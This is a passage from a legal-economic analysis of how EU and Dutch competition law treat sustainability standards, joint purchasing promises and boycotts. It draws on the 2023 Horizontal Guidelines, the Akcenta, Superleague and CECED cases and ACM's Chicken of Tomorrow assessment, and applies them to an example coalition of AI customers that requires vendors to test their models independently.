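The UK authority's similar list of conditions does not mention prices, as Colangelo points out. It focuses on whether the standard would appreciably reduce the availability of suitable products. A group whose standard raised prices might therefore find it easier to satisfy the UK conditions, as long as its members could still sell alternatives.

### When a condition fails, and why the safe harbour is soft

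Under paragraph 552, the European Commission does not presume that a standard is unlawful because it fails one of the six conditions, but the companies need an individual assessment. The relevant factors include the companies' market power, how much of the market the standard covers, how far it limits their independent decisions, what sensitive information they exchange, and whether it has an appreciable negative effect on prices, output, variety, quality or innovation. It counts in the standard's favour if customers can choose other labels or unlabelled products, possibly from the same companies.

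The Commission can be fairly lenient at this stage. In one of its examples, manufacturers with 70% of sales recommend fat levels for processed foods, with support from a publicly funded advertising campaign. The Commission expects every manufacturer to follow the recommendation, which would make the recommended levels a maximum in practice and might reduce consumer choice. It still considers a restriction of competition unlikely, because the manufacturers continue to compete on price, taste, size and brand, and may also compete to offer the least fat. If the agreement did restrict competition, the Commission believes it would probably qualify for exemption.

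The safe harbour is called soft because meeting all six conditions does not guarantee that a standard is safe. In a footnote to paragraph 549, the European Commission says that it or a national authority may still intervene if a standard appreciably restricts competition, for example when several standards together raise prices. Three groups with 18% of a market each would all pass the 20% test, but if each adopted an expensive standard, more than half the market would be affected.

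Little and colleagues doubt that the safe harbour changes much. An authority already has to prove that an agreement has restrictive effects, and the Commission does not commit to anything when companies meet the conditions. They think the Commission could easily overcome the presumption, especially if the companies rely on the absence of a significant price rise. The criticism is fair, but the conditions at least tell companies how to design a standard and what evidence to keep.

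### From the 2022 draft to the final text

The Commission covered environmental agreements in its 2001 guidelines but left them out of the next edition. The 2001 version placed three kinds of agreement outside Article 101(1): loose commitments, agreements with little influence on the market, and agreements that created a genuinely new market. Little and colleagues point out that companies now have to assess such agreements under the current rules, which may lead to similar results but takes more work.

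The Commission published a new draft of the guidelines in March 2022 and adopted the final text on 1 June 2023. Berg (2022) interpreted the draft to mean that an agreement with a genuine sustainability objective could not be a restriction by object. Under the final text, the objective no longer has to be "genuine", but companies must provide evidence of it. Gassler, and Little and colleagues, describe several other changes.

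| Subject | Draft of March 2022 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements outside Article 101(1) | Three kinds | Four kinds, including compliance with binding treaties |
| Holding technology to the legal minimum | No specific example | Restriction by object |
| Limits on members' output | No specific statement | Not a sustainability standard |
| Effect on products | No significant rise in price or loss of choice | No significant rise in price or loss of quality, or a share of at most 20% |
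| Monitoring compliance | A condition of the safe harbour | Helpful but not required |

Business groups had asked the Commission to explain what it meant by a "significant" price rise. It did not set a figure, so larger groups are still uncertain, but it added the 20% alternative, which lets smaller groups avoid the question. Little and colleagues expect the alternative to help few standards, since most need to cover a large part of a market to achieve much.

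Companies also complained that the draft offered little for agreements other than standards, and the Commission did little about this in the final text. It did let companies rely on whichever chapter is more favourable if chapter 9 conflicts with another, although standards remain subject to chapter 9. According to a practitioner's column in PYMNTS (2023), some companies said publicly that the guidelines discouraged them from considering any cooperation with competitors on sustainability.

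Other critics feared that the Commission would allow too much and that consumers would pay more for little improvement. Schinkel argues that companies may use agreements to delay a costly change to cleaner production, and that competition does more than cooperation to promote sustainability. The Commission partly addressed this concern by classing an agreement to do only the legal minimum as a restriction by object. It did not accept his broader argument, because it believes that companies sometimes need to cooperate where regulation leaves a gap or where the first company to invest would bear costs that its rivals could avoid.

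The Commission offers informal guidance on individual agreements that raise questions the chapter leaves open. In October 2022, it relaxed the strict criteria that had discouraged companies from using an earlier version of this procedure. Little and colleagues nevertheless expect companies with sustainability plans to seek help from some national authorities before they approach the Commission.

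## Promises to buy only from compliant suppliers under EU law

The third step open to the example coalition is for its members to promise one another that they will buy only from suppliers that meet the standard. A supplier that falls short then loses all of these buyers at once, whereas if the group only publishes a standard, the supplier can still sell to any buyer who does not mind. The European Commission assesses such promises mainly under chapter 4 of its 2023 guidelines, which covers purchasing agreements.

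The Commission assesses sustainability agreements under the chapter that fits what the companies are doing, together with chapter 9, and does not treat them as a separate legal category. Buyers who agree to use only suppliers that respect certain sustainability standards are coordinating their purchases, so paragraph 524 places their agreement under chapter 4. Kluwer Competition Law Blog welcomed this because the Commission starts from the rules on joint purchasing rather than those on cartels.

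The two chapters overlap, however. In its description of sustainability standards in chapter 9, the European Commission also mentions competitors who agree to buy only sustainably made inputs. The same promise could therefore count as a standard, for which the soft safe harbour allows a combined share of up to 20%, or as joint purchasing, for which the figure is 15%. The difference would matter to the coalition's four banks, which together hold 18% of retail banking. The option of relying on the more favourable chapter does not extend to standards, and the Commission does not explain how to classify an agreement that is both. A cautious group would check its plan against both chapters.

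### Joint purchasing and buyer cartels

The European Commission regards joint purchasing as genuine if two or more buyers jointly negotiate and conclude an agreement with a supplier on at least one trading term. It does not generally class genuine joint purchasing as a restriction by object. The buyers do not have to place a joint order. A representative may negotiate a single term for them, such as a rebate or a delivery guarantee, while each buyer signs its own contract and negotiates the other terms alone.

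In a buyer cartel, the buyers agree among themselves on the price they will pay, the quantity they will take or the suppliers they will use. Each then negotiates with the supplier separately, as if it were an independent customer. The Commission treats this as a restriction by object, so the size of the group does not matter. In one of its examples, five recycling companies agree on the most they will pay for used mobile phones and keep each other informed about their talks with the collectors who sell them. Their agreement is a cartel even though they buy only 12% of the phones, the same share as the smaller version of the example coalition.

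Buyer cartel cases are fairly rare. The Competition Law Association counted seven Commission decisions and eleven by national authorities over twenty years, with fines of up to €799 million. Buyers can be fined even when their agreement concerns an environmental matter. De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Commission fined car manufacturers and their trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. The manufacturers had agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing the cars, and had shared information about their individual contracts with dismantlers. They had also agreed not to promote information about recycling, which kept customers from pressing any of them to do more than the law required.

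To avoid looking like a buyer cartel, a group can make clear to suppliers that it is negotiating for members who will be bound by the result, and set out the form and scope of the cooperation in a written agreement. It does not have to name every member, particularly small ones. Neither step guarantees that the arrangement is lawful. The European Commission points out that it has penalised buyer cartels that began fairly openly, including one in the French beef trade.

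Under paragraph 284, an agreement to stop buying from certain suppliers because of their products' characteristics, their production processes or their working conditions does not have the object of restricting competition. This matters because the Commission's description of a buyer cartel, taken literally, would cover many promises to buy responsibly. Under paragraph 280, buyers who negotiate separately may not first agree among themselves on the source of supply or on quality. Furniture makers that agree to buy only certified timber, and then each negotiate their own contracts, have arguably agreed on both.

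The more specific paragraph presumably prevails, but only for the shared requirement. It would not protect furniture makers who also told one another which sawmills they planned to use or what they would pay for certified timber. The safest arrangement is probably for the group to negotiate the requirement openly with suppliers on its members' behalf, and for each member to negotiate everything else alone.

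### The 15% threshold and the risks above it

For genuine joint purchasing, the main question is whether the group has enough market power to do harm. The European Commission usually considers this unlikely if the members' combined share is no more than 15% in both the purchasing and the selling market. Even if such a group did restrict competition, the Commission believes it would probably qualify for exemption, unless the restriction was by object. Businesses asked for a higher threshold when the Commission revised its guidelines, but it kept the 15%, according to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*.

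The selling market matters only where members compete with one another as sellers. In another of the Commission's examples, seven large retail chains from different countries negotiate jointly with a maker of biscuits and fruit juice. Each chain has 15% to 20% of its local retail markets, but they do not compete for the same shoppers. The Commission therefore sees little risk to competition between them. It also has little concern about the alliance's share of up to 18% in each national purchasing market.

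If a group's market share is above 15%, the Commission studies how concentrated the market is, how closely the members compete, what margins they earn, what they are buying and how much power the suppliers have. In one example, 150 small retailers buy jointly and hold 23% of both the purchasing and selling markets. The Commission considers a restriction unlikely because two larger competitors, with 25% and 35%, would prevent them from keeping prices high. It is more cautious about five steel manufacturers that buy 40% of the iron ore in their country and obtain a 20% discount. If none of them then lowers its steel price, that may be a sign they are colluding as sellers.

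Strong buyers are most likely to discourage suppliers from investing when the suppliers have already made investments that are useful only to the group. A demanding standard can require such investments. If a supplier pays for a test that no other customer values, it cannot recover the cost elsewhere, and the group can then press it for a lower price. Buyers could reduce the problem by signing longer contracts or accepting a certificate that other customers also recognise.

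The European Commission considers a large group more likely to shut out rival buyers if there are few suppliers and new ones would find it hard to enter the market. A strict standard could increase this risk. If only three suppliers meet it and the group reserves most of their capacity, a rival that wants to meet the same standard may still have to use a worse supplier.

Buying together can also give competing members similar costs. Suppose two manufacturers each have variable costs of €100 a unit. If €60 of that goes on inputs they buy jointly, each knows most of the other's variable costs and can more easily predict the other's prices. If only €1 does, each learns almost nothing. Retailers that buy together may also resist a supplier's price increase less firmly, because they know their rivals will pay it too and they can all pass it on to shoppers.

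The Commission wrote this part of the guidelines mainly with buyers seeking lower prices in mind. A labour or safety requirement usually raises suppliers' costs, so the most likely harm is that customers pay more, lose a cheaper option or lose a supplier. The buyers' combined share of the market also matters. Suppose a market absorbs 1,000 units a year and a new supplier needs to sell 150 to break even. If buyers of 12% of those units refuse to deal with it, it can still compete for the other 880. If the buyers account for 90%, only 100 units remain, which is too few to break even, so the supplier must comply or close.

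### Horizontal and vertical boycotts

The European Commission distinguishes between horizontal and vertical boycotts. In a horizontal boycott, companies try to exclude an actual or potential competitor from the market where they sell. The Commission classes this as a restriction by object. In a vertical boycott, buyers agree not to buy from particular suppliers. This can also be a restriction by object but generally is not, so an authority has to examine its effects.

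The leading case on a horizontal boycott concerned Akcenta, a Czech company that exchanged foreign currency by bank transfer for customers in Slovakia. It needed current accounts at Slovak banks to do this. Three major banks agreed to close its accounts and open no new ones. They held 56% of the market for current accounts, according to a presentation by Michaela Nosa. Slovakia's competition authority found in 2009 that they had acted because Akcenta was taking their customers and reducing their profits, and fined them about €10.2 million in total.

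The banks replied that Akcenta had no licence from the Slovak central bank, although it had a Czech one. They argued that it was therefore trading illegally and could not count as a competitor. They also claimed, Nosa reports, that they had met only to tell one another about the missing licence and to protect their clients, but evidence that the authority seized in surprise inspections contradicted this. One bank challenged its fine, and the Slovak Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether it mattered that the excluded company was operating illegally.

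The Court answered in February 2013 that it did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An agreement intended to exclude a competitor* (2013) explains that competition law protects the structure of the market as well as individual competitors. The banks' agreement had the object of restricting competition, so the finding did not depend on its actual effects or on Akcenta's alleged illegality. The Court also rejected the bank's argument that the employee who attended the meeting had no authority to make such an agreement, observing that companies rarely give their representatives a formal mandate to break the law.

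The banks could not obtain an exemption either, because the boycott was not indispensable. They could have complained to the authorities if they wanted Akcenta to comply with Slovak law. According to Lexgo's *Alleged illegal operations no justification for a boycott by competitors*, none of them had questioned the legality of Akcenta's business before the investigation began, which made their explanation harder to believe. The law firm Kinstellar thought that raising the issue earlier was unlikely to have changed the outcome, because the Court saw enforcing the law as a task for public authorities. The Slovak Supreme Court closely followed the Court's judgment.

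The three banks in the case were removing a rival, whereas customers that refuse an unsafe supplier usually have nothing to gain from its disappearance, so the case is only a limited guide for buyers. But under the judgment, if the coalition's four banks jointly stopped buying from an AI vendor that had begun to offer payment services to consumers, they could not escape a finding of a horizontal boycott by proving that the vendor was breaking AI law. They would do better to report the vendor to the regulator and each decide alone whether to keep buying from it.

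### Public-interest arguments after Superleague

The Slovak banks claimed to be defending the law. Other groups have argued that a restriction served the public interest, and the Court has sometimes held that such agreements fall outside Article 101(1). In Wouters, it reached that conclusion about the Dutch bar's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect client confidentiality.

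The Court applied the same reasoning to sport in Meca-Medina (2006). Two long-distance swimmers had tested positive for nandrolone, a banned steroid, and argued that the anti-doping rules broke competition law. The Court agreed that competition law applied, since an unjustified ban could exclude an athlete from the sport. But it held that keeping sport fair inherently requires some limits on athletes' freedom, and that the swimmers had not shown that these rules went further than necessary.

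This argument is attractive to a group whose standard mainly benefits people other than its own customers. The group has to show that its aim is legitimate and that the restriction is both inherent in pursuing that aim and proportionate. If it succeeds, it does not need an exemption, so it does not have to prove that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.

The Court narrowed the argument in its Superleague judgment of December 2023, six months after the Commission adopted its guidelines. Twelve football clubs had announced a new European competition, the Super League, in 2021. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, threatened to exclude the clubs and their players from existing competitions. The Court held that a power to approve or block rival competitions restricts competition by object unless transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria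 govern its use. It also held that Wouters and Meca-Medina do not apply to restrictions by object. Companies can defend such a restriction only by proving that it meets the four conditions for exemption.

A buying group can therefore rely on Wouters only if its promise is not a restriction by object. Most vertical boycotts are not, but the Court developed the Wouters argument mainly for bodies that regulate a profession or a sport, and twelve AI customers have no comparable role. The Commission also seems unwilling to accept the argument for sustainability agreements, so it is better as a fallback than as the basis for a purchasing promise.

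### Conditional promises and boycotts

A promise to buy only from compliant suppliers always excludes some suppliers, so exclusion alone does not make the promise an unlawful boycott. The Commission offers no checklist for telling the two apart, but given the distinction between horizontal and vertical boycotts, the natural first question is whether the excluded supplier competes with members of the buying group. An authority will be much more suspicious if the supplier does, or might soon do so.

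The reason for the refusal also matters. Paragraph 284 covers product characteristics, production processes and working conditions, and mentions unsustainable products only as an example. This helps buyers concerned with safety, who may be unable to show a sustainability objective under chapter 9. The coalition could argue that outside testing before release is part of a vendor's production process. It would find it much harder to fit a refusal into paragraph 284 if its objection were that the vendor sells cheaply to the members' rivals.

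The supplier should also be able to regain the group's business by meeting the requirement. If the coalition requires independent testing, a vendor knows what it has to do, and once its models have been tested, the coalition no longer has that reason to refuse it. An agreement to avoid a named vendor whatever it does gives the vendor no such opportunity. A general rule can have the same defect if the group applies it selectively. If two vendors release untested models and the coalition drops only the one that competes with its banks, the rule will look like a pretext.

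Naming a supplier does not always make an agreement unlawful, because joint negotiators need to be able to threaten to stop buying. In the example of the seven retail chains, the alliance asks its members to stop ordering biscuits and juice from the manufacturer while the talks are deadlocked. The European Commission accepts such collective threats as part of joint purchasing if they concern the products under negotiation and end when talks resume or the parties agree. It then assesses their effects together with those of the whole arrangement. Shoppers in the example could still buy substitutes, or find the same products in other shops.

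On that reasoning, the coalition could openly negotiate with a vendor over testing and suspend its purchases until the vendor agreed. The coalition's legal position would be weaker if it never told the vendor what it wanted, or if it still refused to buy after the vendor complied. Members should also remain free to choose among compliant vendors, negotiate their own prices and decide how much to buy.

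### Coalitions that authorities have reviewed

One of the earliest cases was the German retailers' living-wage initiative for banana workers, which the national competition authority accepted in January 2022. The retailers had agreed on voluntary common goals for the wages of workers who grew their own-brand bananas. They planned to buy more responsibly, monitor wages and gradually sell more bananas that met these goals. They did not share prices or margins with each other, so each retailer still had to decide what to pay for bananas and what to charge for them.

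The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave similar advice to the Fairtrade Foundation in December 2023. The foundation wanted supermarkets to commit to buying additional Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa under longer contracts, so that growers could afford to invest in more sustainable farming. The authority did not expect this to harm competition, because the extra purchases would be small relative to the market and the supermarkets would still set their own prices. The authority's general rules on joint purchasing largely match the EU's, according to Linklaters' *UK buying groups get some pointers in the new Horizontal Guidance*.

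On 9 July 2025 the European Commission issued the first two letters under its relaxed procedure for informal guidance, and both concerned groups of buyers. It had earlier issued two informal guidance letters, both about the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*.

BMW, Mercedes, Volkswagen and the industrial group Thyssenkrupp wanted to negotiate jointly for licences to standard-essential patents, which a manufacturer must use to make products that work with a common standard such as 4G or wifi. De Brauw explains that the Commission saw this as a new form of cooperation resembling joint purchasing. It considered harm unlikely because the negotiating group would probably account for no more than 15% of total demand for the patents, which many other industries also use. Freshfields' *European Commission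 gives informal guidance on port equipment* describes that figure as a key condition and adds that the group may negotiate only over standards that are not specific to cars.

The Commission was not concerned that the car makers' combined share of their selling market was above 15%. Mondaq's *First informal guidance letters on sustainability related agreements* notes that the licences cost very little compared with a finished car, so sharing that cost would hardly help the companies predict one another's prices. Germany's competition authority had reached the same conclusion in June 2024. According to Freshfields, it found that the group exceeded the 15% threshold in some cases, but that the licences usually made up less than 1% of a vehicle's production costs. The Commission also took into account that patent holders could refuse joint negotiations or leave them at any time, and that the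 group was open to other companies in the industry.

The reasoning about costs could help the coalition's four banks. If AI services are a small part of the cost of running a bank, the banks' 18% share of retail banking should matter less. But vendors would be less free to stay out than the patent holders were. A patent holder could still negotiate with each car maker separately, while a vendor that declined to discuss the coalition's safety standard would lose twelve customers.

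The other letter concerned the vehicles that carry containers around ports, which mostly run on diesel. APM Terminals, part of the shipping group Maersk, wanted to buy battery-electric carriers jointly with other port operators and to agree on minimum technical specifications for them. The operators had hesitated to buy electric models because these cost much more than diesel ones and because one supplier's chargers might not work with another's vehicles. They hoped that combining some of their orders would lower the price and give suppliers a clearer idea of future demand.

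The Commission had no objection as long as the operators adopted the safeguards listed in CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*. Each operator must remain able to buy carriers independently. The operators must cap the volume they buy together, so that they do not gain too much power over suppliers, and exchange only the sensitive information the agreement strictly requires. According to Steptoe's *Guidance in uncharted territory*, any port operator can join on fair terms.

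Guidance letters give companies limited protection. The port letter applies for five years, but it creates no rights and gives no protection if the facts differ materially from those APM Terminals supplied. A court may also disagree with it. In December 2025, De Brauw knew of only these two letters under the relaxed procedure and thought it too early to say whether more would follow regularly. The Commission has also offered guidance to defence companies, including on joint purchases of raw materials, according to Mondaq's *The EU's Defense Readiness Roadmap and Omnibus*. In October 2026, Legal 500's *Proceed With Caution* described the 2023 guidelines, which were still the EU's framework, as more permissive than the American approach.

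None of these four groups promised to stop buying from suppliers that fell short. The retailers and supermarkets agreed to buy more of the better product, the port operators kept the right to buy separately, and the car makers were negotiating over licences. The coalition could similarly commit each member to buy a growing share of its AI services from compliant vendors. That would put less pressure on non-compliant vendors than a complete refusal to buy from them, but it would be much closer to what authorities have already accepted.

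The Soy Moratorium in Brazil is closer to what the coalition has in mind. Traders and exporters agreed not to buy soy from parts of the Amazon deforested after 2008. De Brauw reports that Brazil's competition authority opened a cartel investigation in August 2025 and ordered the companies to suspend the agreement, even though some government bodies had signed it. The traders had exchanged data on the price, volume and origin of their soy to enforce the agreement, which allowed them to set purchasing conditions together and give suppliers joint ultimatums. In the EU, refusing to buy such soy would probably not be a restriction by object under paragraph 284. The traders would still have to explain why they needed to know one another's prices, since an independent monitor could have checked where the soy came from without that information.

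## How EU law weighs wider benefits against lost competition

A promise to refuse certain suppliers can be lawful even if it restricts competition, but the buyers must prove that it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3). Businesses complained about this burden during the consultation on the 2023 guidelines. According to Little and colleagues, businesses wanted to know what data they would need and how to weigh harm to one group of customers against benefits to another. The final guidelines resolve some of these questions.

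### The gain and the competition that remains

The European Commission reads the first condition broadly, so cleaner technology, better products and more reliable supply chains all count as improvements. But the companies need objective, concrete and verifiable evidence. If they claim that a standard will reduce water pollution, they must explain how and estimate by how much.

The fourth condition, that some competition must remain, is often easier to meet. An agreement may cover a whole industry if its members still compete vigorously on at least one important factor, such as price. Members may also suspend competition for a limited period if this has no lasting effect.

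### Why acting alone would not be enough

Under the indispensability condition, companies must show that their agreement, and each restriction in it, is reasonably necessary to achieve the benefit, and that no less restrictive method is economically practicable. The European Commission examines this before it assesses what consumers gain, because it does not count the effects of unnecessary restrictions.

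The Commission starts from the view that each company should decide for itself how to become more sustainable, because customers who want sustainable products will reward the companies that offer them. A group therefore has to explain what prevents its members from acting alone. A company that pays to introduce customers to a greener product may find that rivals copy it without bearing that cost. A label may need many users to cover the fixed costs of running it. Customers may also misjudge what they are buying, for example by assuming that a bigger box holds more.

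Buyers could show that they needed to act together by pointing to failed attempts to act separately. A supplier's letters turning down their individual requests for a safety test would be good evidence.

Companies must also justify each restriction. A common minimum standard is generally enough, so companies that forbid one another to deal in anything below it must explain why a label would not work. To justify its members' promise to refuse non-compliant vendors, the example coalition would similarly have to show why publishing its standard was not enough.

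Companies do not need an agreement to do what the law already requires. They may need one to go substantially further, or to reach the law's goal sooner or more cheaply where the law allows this. They must identify the problem that existing rules leave unsolved, but they do not have to wait for a new law to address it.

Regulation can also cancel out the benefit. Under a fixed emissions cap, companies that pollute less free up allowances for others, so total pollution stays the same unless the authorities lower the cap.

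The European consumer organisation BEUC generally prefers legislation. In *Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations and Horizontal Guidelines* (2022), its response to the Commission's draft, it argues that the legislator should decide when an obligation begins, although it accepts that companies could seek an exemption for complying early. Holmes (2022), in *Revised draft Horizontal Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, written with the environmental law charity ClientEarth, is more favourable to companies that want to move faster than the law. But he warns that some companies justify an agreement by pointing to weak laws they lobbied for.

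### Three kinds of benefit to consumers

Consumers receive a fair share if they are no worse off as a group. Companies may show this using one or more of the three kinds of benefit that the European Commission recognises.

Individual use value benefits come from using the product. Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better, and a product made of a more durable material may last longer. Companies need evidence of the improvement and of its value to customers. In one of the Commission's examples, producers agree to stop selling the least efficient washing machines, so people who used to buy them pay at least €40 to €70 more. The average buyer recovers this through lower electricity and water bills within one to two years, and almost all buyers do within four. Since the machines last at least five years, buyers as a group gain.

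Individual non-use value benefits arise when customers value a product for its effect on others. Someone may pay more for furniture made from sustainably grown wood, even though it is no better as furniture, because they want to prevent deforestation. Companies can measure this benefit by finding out how much extra customers are willing to pay. Suppose a standard adds 50 cents to the price of a packet of coffee. If half the customers would pay 80 cents more for the growers' sake and the other half 30 cents, the average is 55 cents, which covers the increase. The benefit is sufficient even though half the customers are worse off, because the Commission looks at the overall effect on consumers.

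Surveys are a weak basis for such figures, because people may say they would pay more than they actually do. In a 2020 BEUC survey in 11 countries, only one in five consumers said they would spend more on sustainable food. In an EU poll the same year, 66% said they would pay 10% more for farm products with a limited carbon footprint. BEUC recommends independent surveys, or experiments that observe how people behave. The Commission wants surveys to give people enough context, and warns companies against projecting their own preferences onto customers.

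Holmes's more basic objection is that pollution is a problem because buyers do not fully account for the damage to others, so their willingness to pay will understate the value of preventing it.

The third kind, collective benefits, partly addresses that objection. These benefits reach a wider section of society, whether or not individual customers value them. Cleaner air is one example, and a lower risk of catastrophe from AI could in principle be another. The European Commission asks companies to:

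1. describe the benefits clearly and show that they have occurred or are likely to;
2. define who receives them;
3. show that consumers in the relevant market substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or form part of them;
4. show that those consumers' share of the benefits, together with any individual benefits, outweighs the harm to them.

Reports by public authorities or recognised academic organisations are particularly useful evidence. If companies cannot calculate the benefit from the data, they may use other evidence of a clear and more than marginal effect on the consumers concerned. The Commission says it has little experience of measuring collective benefits and plans to give more guidance.

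Collective benefits often depend on wide participation. If only two of ten washing machine producers withdraw their dirtier models, customers can still buy similar ones from the other eight. The example coalition might therefore find it harder to prove a collective benefit with 12% of purchases than with 35%, although the larger share would also give it more power to harm competition.

Companies must also discount future benefits. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit worth €100 in ten years counts as about €74 today.

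### Why customers must be among the beneficiaries

The European Commission normally weighs an agreement's harms and benefits within the affected market. The EU courts have allowed companies to count benefits in a related market if substantially the same consumers receive them, and the Commission applies this reasoning to collective benefits. De Brauw (2023) concludes that the assessment remains tied to consumer welfare. People who pay more for a product may be compensated by a benefit they receive as citizens, but not by one that only other people receive.

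In one European Commission example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. In another, clothing companies switch to cotton grown with less fertiliser and water, which improves the environment where the cotton grows, but few of their customers live there. The companies can count that improvement only to the extent that their customers are willing to pay for it.

An invented example shows how much the overlap matters. A country has 10 million inhabitants, and its paint makers sell 3 million tins of varnish a year. They agree to remove a solvent whose fumes drift across the whole country. The change adds €10 to the price of a tin, so customers pay €30 million more a year, but it also prevents illness valued at €100 million a year, or €10 for each inhabitant. Total sales are the same whether many people each buy a little varnish or a few people each buy a lot.

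| Share of inhabitants who buy varnish | Extra cost to customers | Health benefit to customers | Net result for customers | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | €30 million | €80 million | +€50 million | +€70 million |
| 50% | €30 million | €50 million | +€20 million | +€70 million |
| 30% | €30 million | €30 million | 0 | +€70 million |
| 10% | €30 million | €10 million | −€20 million | +€70 million |

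The minimum share is the extra cost divided by the total benefit, here 30%. Below that, the agreement fails the Commission's test even though society gains just as much. If only 10% of inhabitants buy varnish, each customer pays €30 more and receives a health benefit of €10. The makers could still meet the condition by proving that customers would pay, on average, at least another €20 each to protect their neighbours.

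The Commission does not say how large a "substantial" overlap must be, but it considers such an overlap less likely when the benefits are spread across a large section of society. Yet all the varnish customers breathe the country's air, so they form part of the beneficiaries even if they are only 10% of the population. On that reading, the makers would pass the third step of the test for collective benefits but fail the fourth, because the customers' share of the benefit is too small.

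### The CECED washing machine decision

The main precedent for counting collective benefits is the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), known as CECED after the trade association of European appliance makers. The Official Journal dates the decision 24 January 1999, but CECED (2004) dates it 24 January 2000, and Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) appeared in February 2000. Companies could then still ask the Commission for an exemption in advance.

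Manufacturers with about 95% of the market had agreed to stop making or importing most machines in energy classes D to G. These classes made up 10% to 11% of sales in 1997, but 63% of the models available in 1995. The European Commission held that the agreement had the object of restricting competition, because it reduced choice and assured makers of efficient machines that the other members would not offer less efficient ones. But the Commission also found that the agreement met all four conditions, and exempted it until the end of 2001.

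Upgrading a machine to class C added about €6 to €60 to its production cost. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, and machines lasted 12 years on average. The Commission also cited the association's estimate that the agreement would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3.5 million tonnes by 2010. It valued each tonne at €41 to €61, so the carbon saving would be worth roughly €144 million to €214 million.

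After including other pollutants, the Commission estimated that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It said these benefits would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing.

The Commission considered three less restrictive alternatives. If the industry set only an overall efficiency target, powerful retailers could keep ordering the least efficient machines. Information campaigns would achieve less, because buyers do not take the cost of pollution into account. The EU's ecolabel rewarded the best machines but was not designed to remove the worst. The manufacturers still competed on price, brand and technical features.

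The Commission later closed its examination of similar agreements on dishwashers and electric water heaters after finding that their energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions, according to European Sources Online.

CECED is often cited in the argument over whether a benefit to society is enough on its own, but the Commission did not have to settle that question because the agreement would probably have met the condition either way. Buyers gained from lower bills. Even without that saving, a benefit to society seven times the cost would compensate them in full if they received a seventh of it, and between 77% and 96% of households in EU countries owned a washing machine.

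### Full compensation or a fair share

The European Commission currently holds that consumers in the market must be fully compensated. The best argument for this is that elected governments should decide when one group pays for another's benefit. BEUC points out that governments have the authority to make such choices and can help poorer people with the cost, while competition authorities have no mandate to do so beyond what the law provides. Companies mainly pursue profit, so they may choose the standard that suits them best and leave their customers to pay for it.

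Holmes replies that the treaty promises consumers a "fair" share of the benefit, which need not be full compensation. He also relies on the EU principle that the polluter should pay, and says the Commission has in effect required that the polluter benefit instead. If only a tenth of the population buys varnish, the other nine-tenths suffer €90 million of harm a year from a product they do not use. The buyers have had cheap varnish while others bore that harm, so it seems odd to insist on compensating them when the damage stops.

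His argument is convincing where the product itself causes the damage, but it does not settle how much customers may lose. Holmes endorses the Dutch authority's view that "appreciable objective advantages", a phrase from the European Court of Justice's Mastercard judgment, are enough. BEUC objects that the phrase concerns the first condition, not consumers' share of the benefits, and that it is too low a standard.

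BEUC takes a middle position. For environmental benefits that are recognised as global, it would accept a "material share" for customers, even if this does not fully compensate them. For labour standards and purely local environmental benefits, it thinks companies should still have to justify the benefits by showing what customers are willing to pay. Cotton growers would then depend on how much distant shoppers would pay to help them, though BEUC argues that governments should protect the growers through regulation.

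Austria amended its competition law in 2021 so that an agreement's substantial contribution to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy can count as consumers' fair share of its benefits. Morais Leitão's *Perspectives on Sustainability and Antitrust Law* calls this the world's first "green exemption" in antitrust law. Agreements that affect trade between member states must still satisfy Article 101. The European Court of Justice could interpret that article more leniently than the Commission does, as the Dutch authority already has for some environmental agreements.

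## The Dutch authority's policy rule and its cases

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) enforces Article 101 and a matching Dutch prohibition. It has been more willing than the European Commission to let competitors cooperate on the environment. Since 4 October 2023 it has followed the Commission's guidelines, but under a policy rule of that date it will in principle take no action against two further kinds of agreement. ACM has assessed two plans in which retailers jointly set terms for their suppliers. It rejected the first, on chicken, and accepted the second, on illegal pesticides.

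### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013, Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed to raise the minimum standard for chicken sold in supermarkets. They called the result the Chicken of Tomorrow. Each bird would live for 45 days instead of 40, and farmers would keep 19 birds per square metre instead of 21. The birds would also get straw bales or grain to occupy them, and at least six hours of unbroken darkness instead of four. Farmers would use fewer antibiotics and emit less ammonia and fine dust.

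The supermarkets were to write the standard into their purchasing conditions. According to ACM, they would buy only chicken that met it, and regular chicken would disappear from their shelves by 2020. They could still sell chicken raised to a higher standard. The standard did not bind butchers, market traders or exporters, but the participating supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought.

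In January 2015, ACM objected to the plan in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*. Shoppers would lose the option of buying regular chicken, so the plan needed an exemption, which required that consumers gain at least as much as they paid. ACM's economists had measured consumers' gains and costs with a research institute at Tilburg University. *Economische effecten van ‘Kip van Morgen’* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014) sets out the calculation.

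To calculate the cost, they started from an estimate that the standard would add 22.2 cents per kilogram of live chicken. Only 16% of a bird's live weight is breast fillet, so they divided by 0.16, and then by 0.95 for the supermarkets' share of fillet sales. The result was €1.46 per kilogram of fillet, and they assumed consumers would pay all of it.

To value the improvement in animal welfare, they ran a choice experiment with 1,603 households. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each offering a choice of two chickens or neither. The chickens differed in price and in six other features: lifespan, space, access to the outdoors, certainty of full stunning before slaughter, how many other people bought the same kind, and who monitored animal welfare. Someone who chooses the more expensive chicken shows that they are willing to pay for its better features.

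The economists treated the appeal of a chicken as a weighted sum of its features and estimated the weights from the answers. They then converted each weight into money:

value of a feature in euros = weight of the feature ÷ weight of a one-euro price cut

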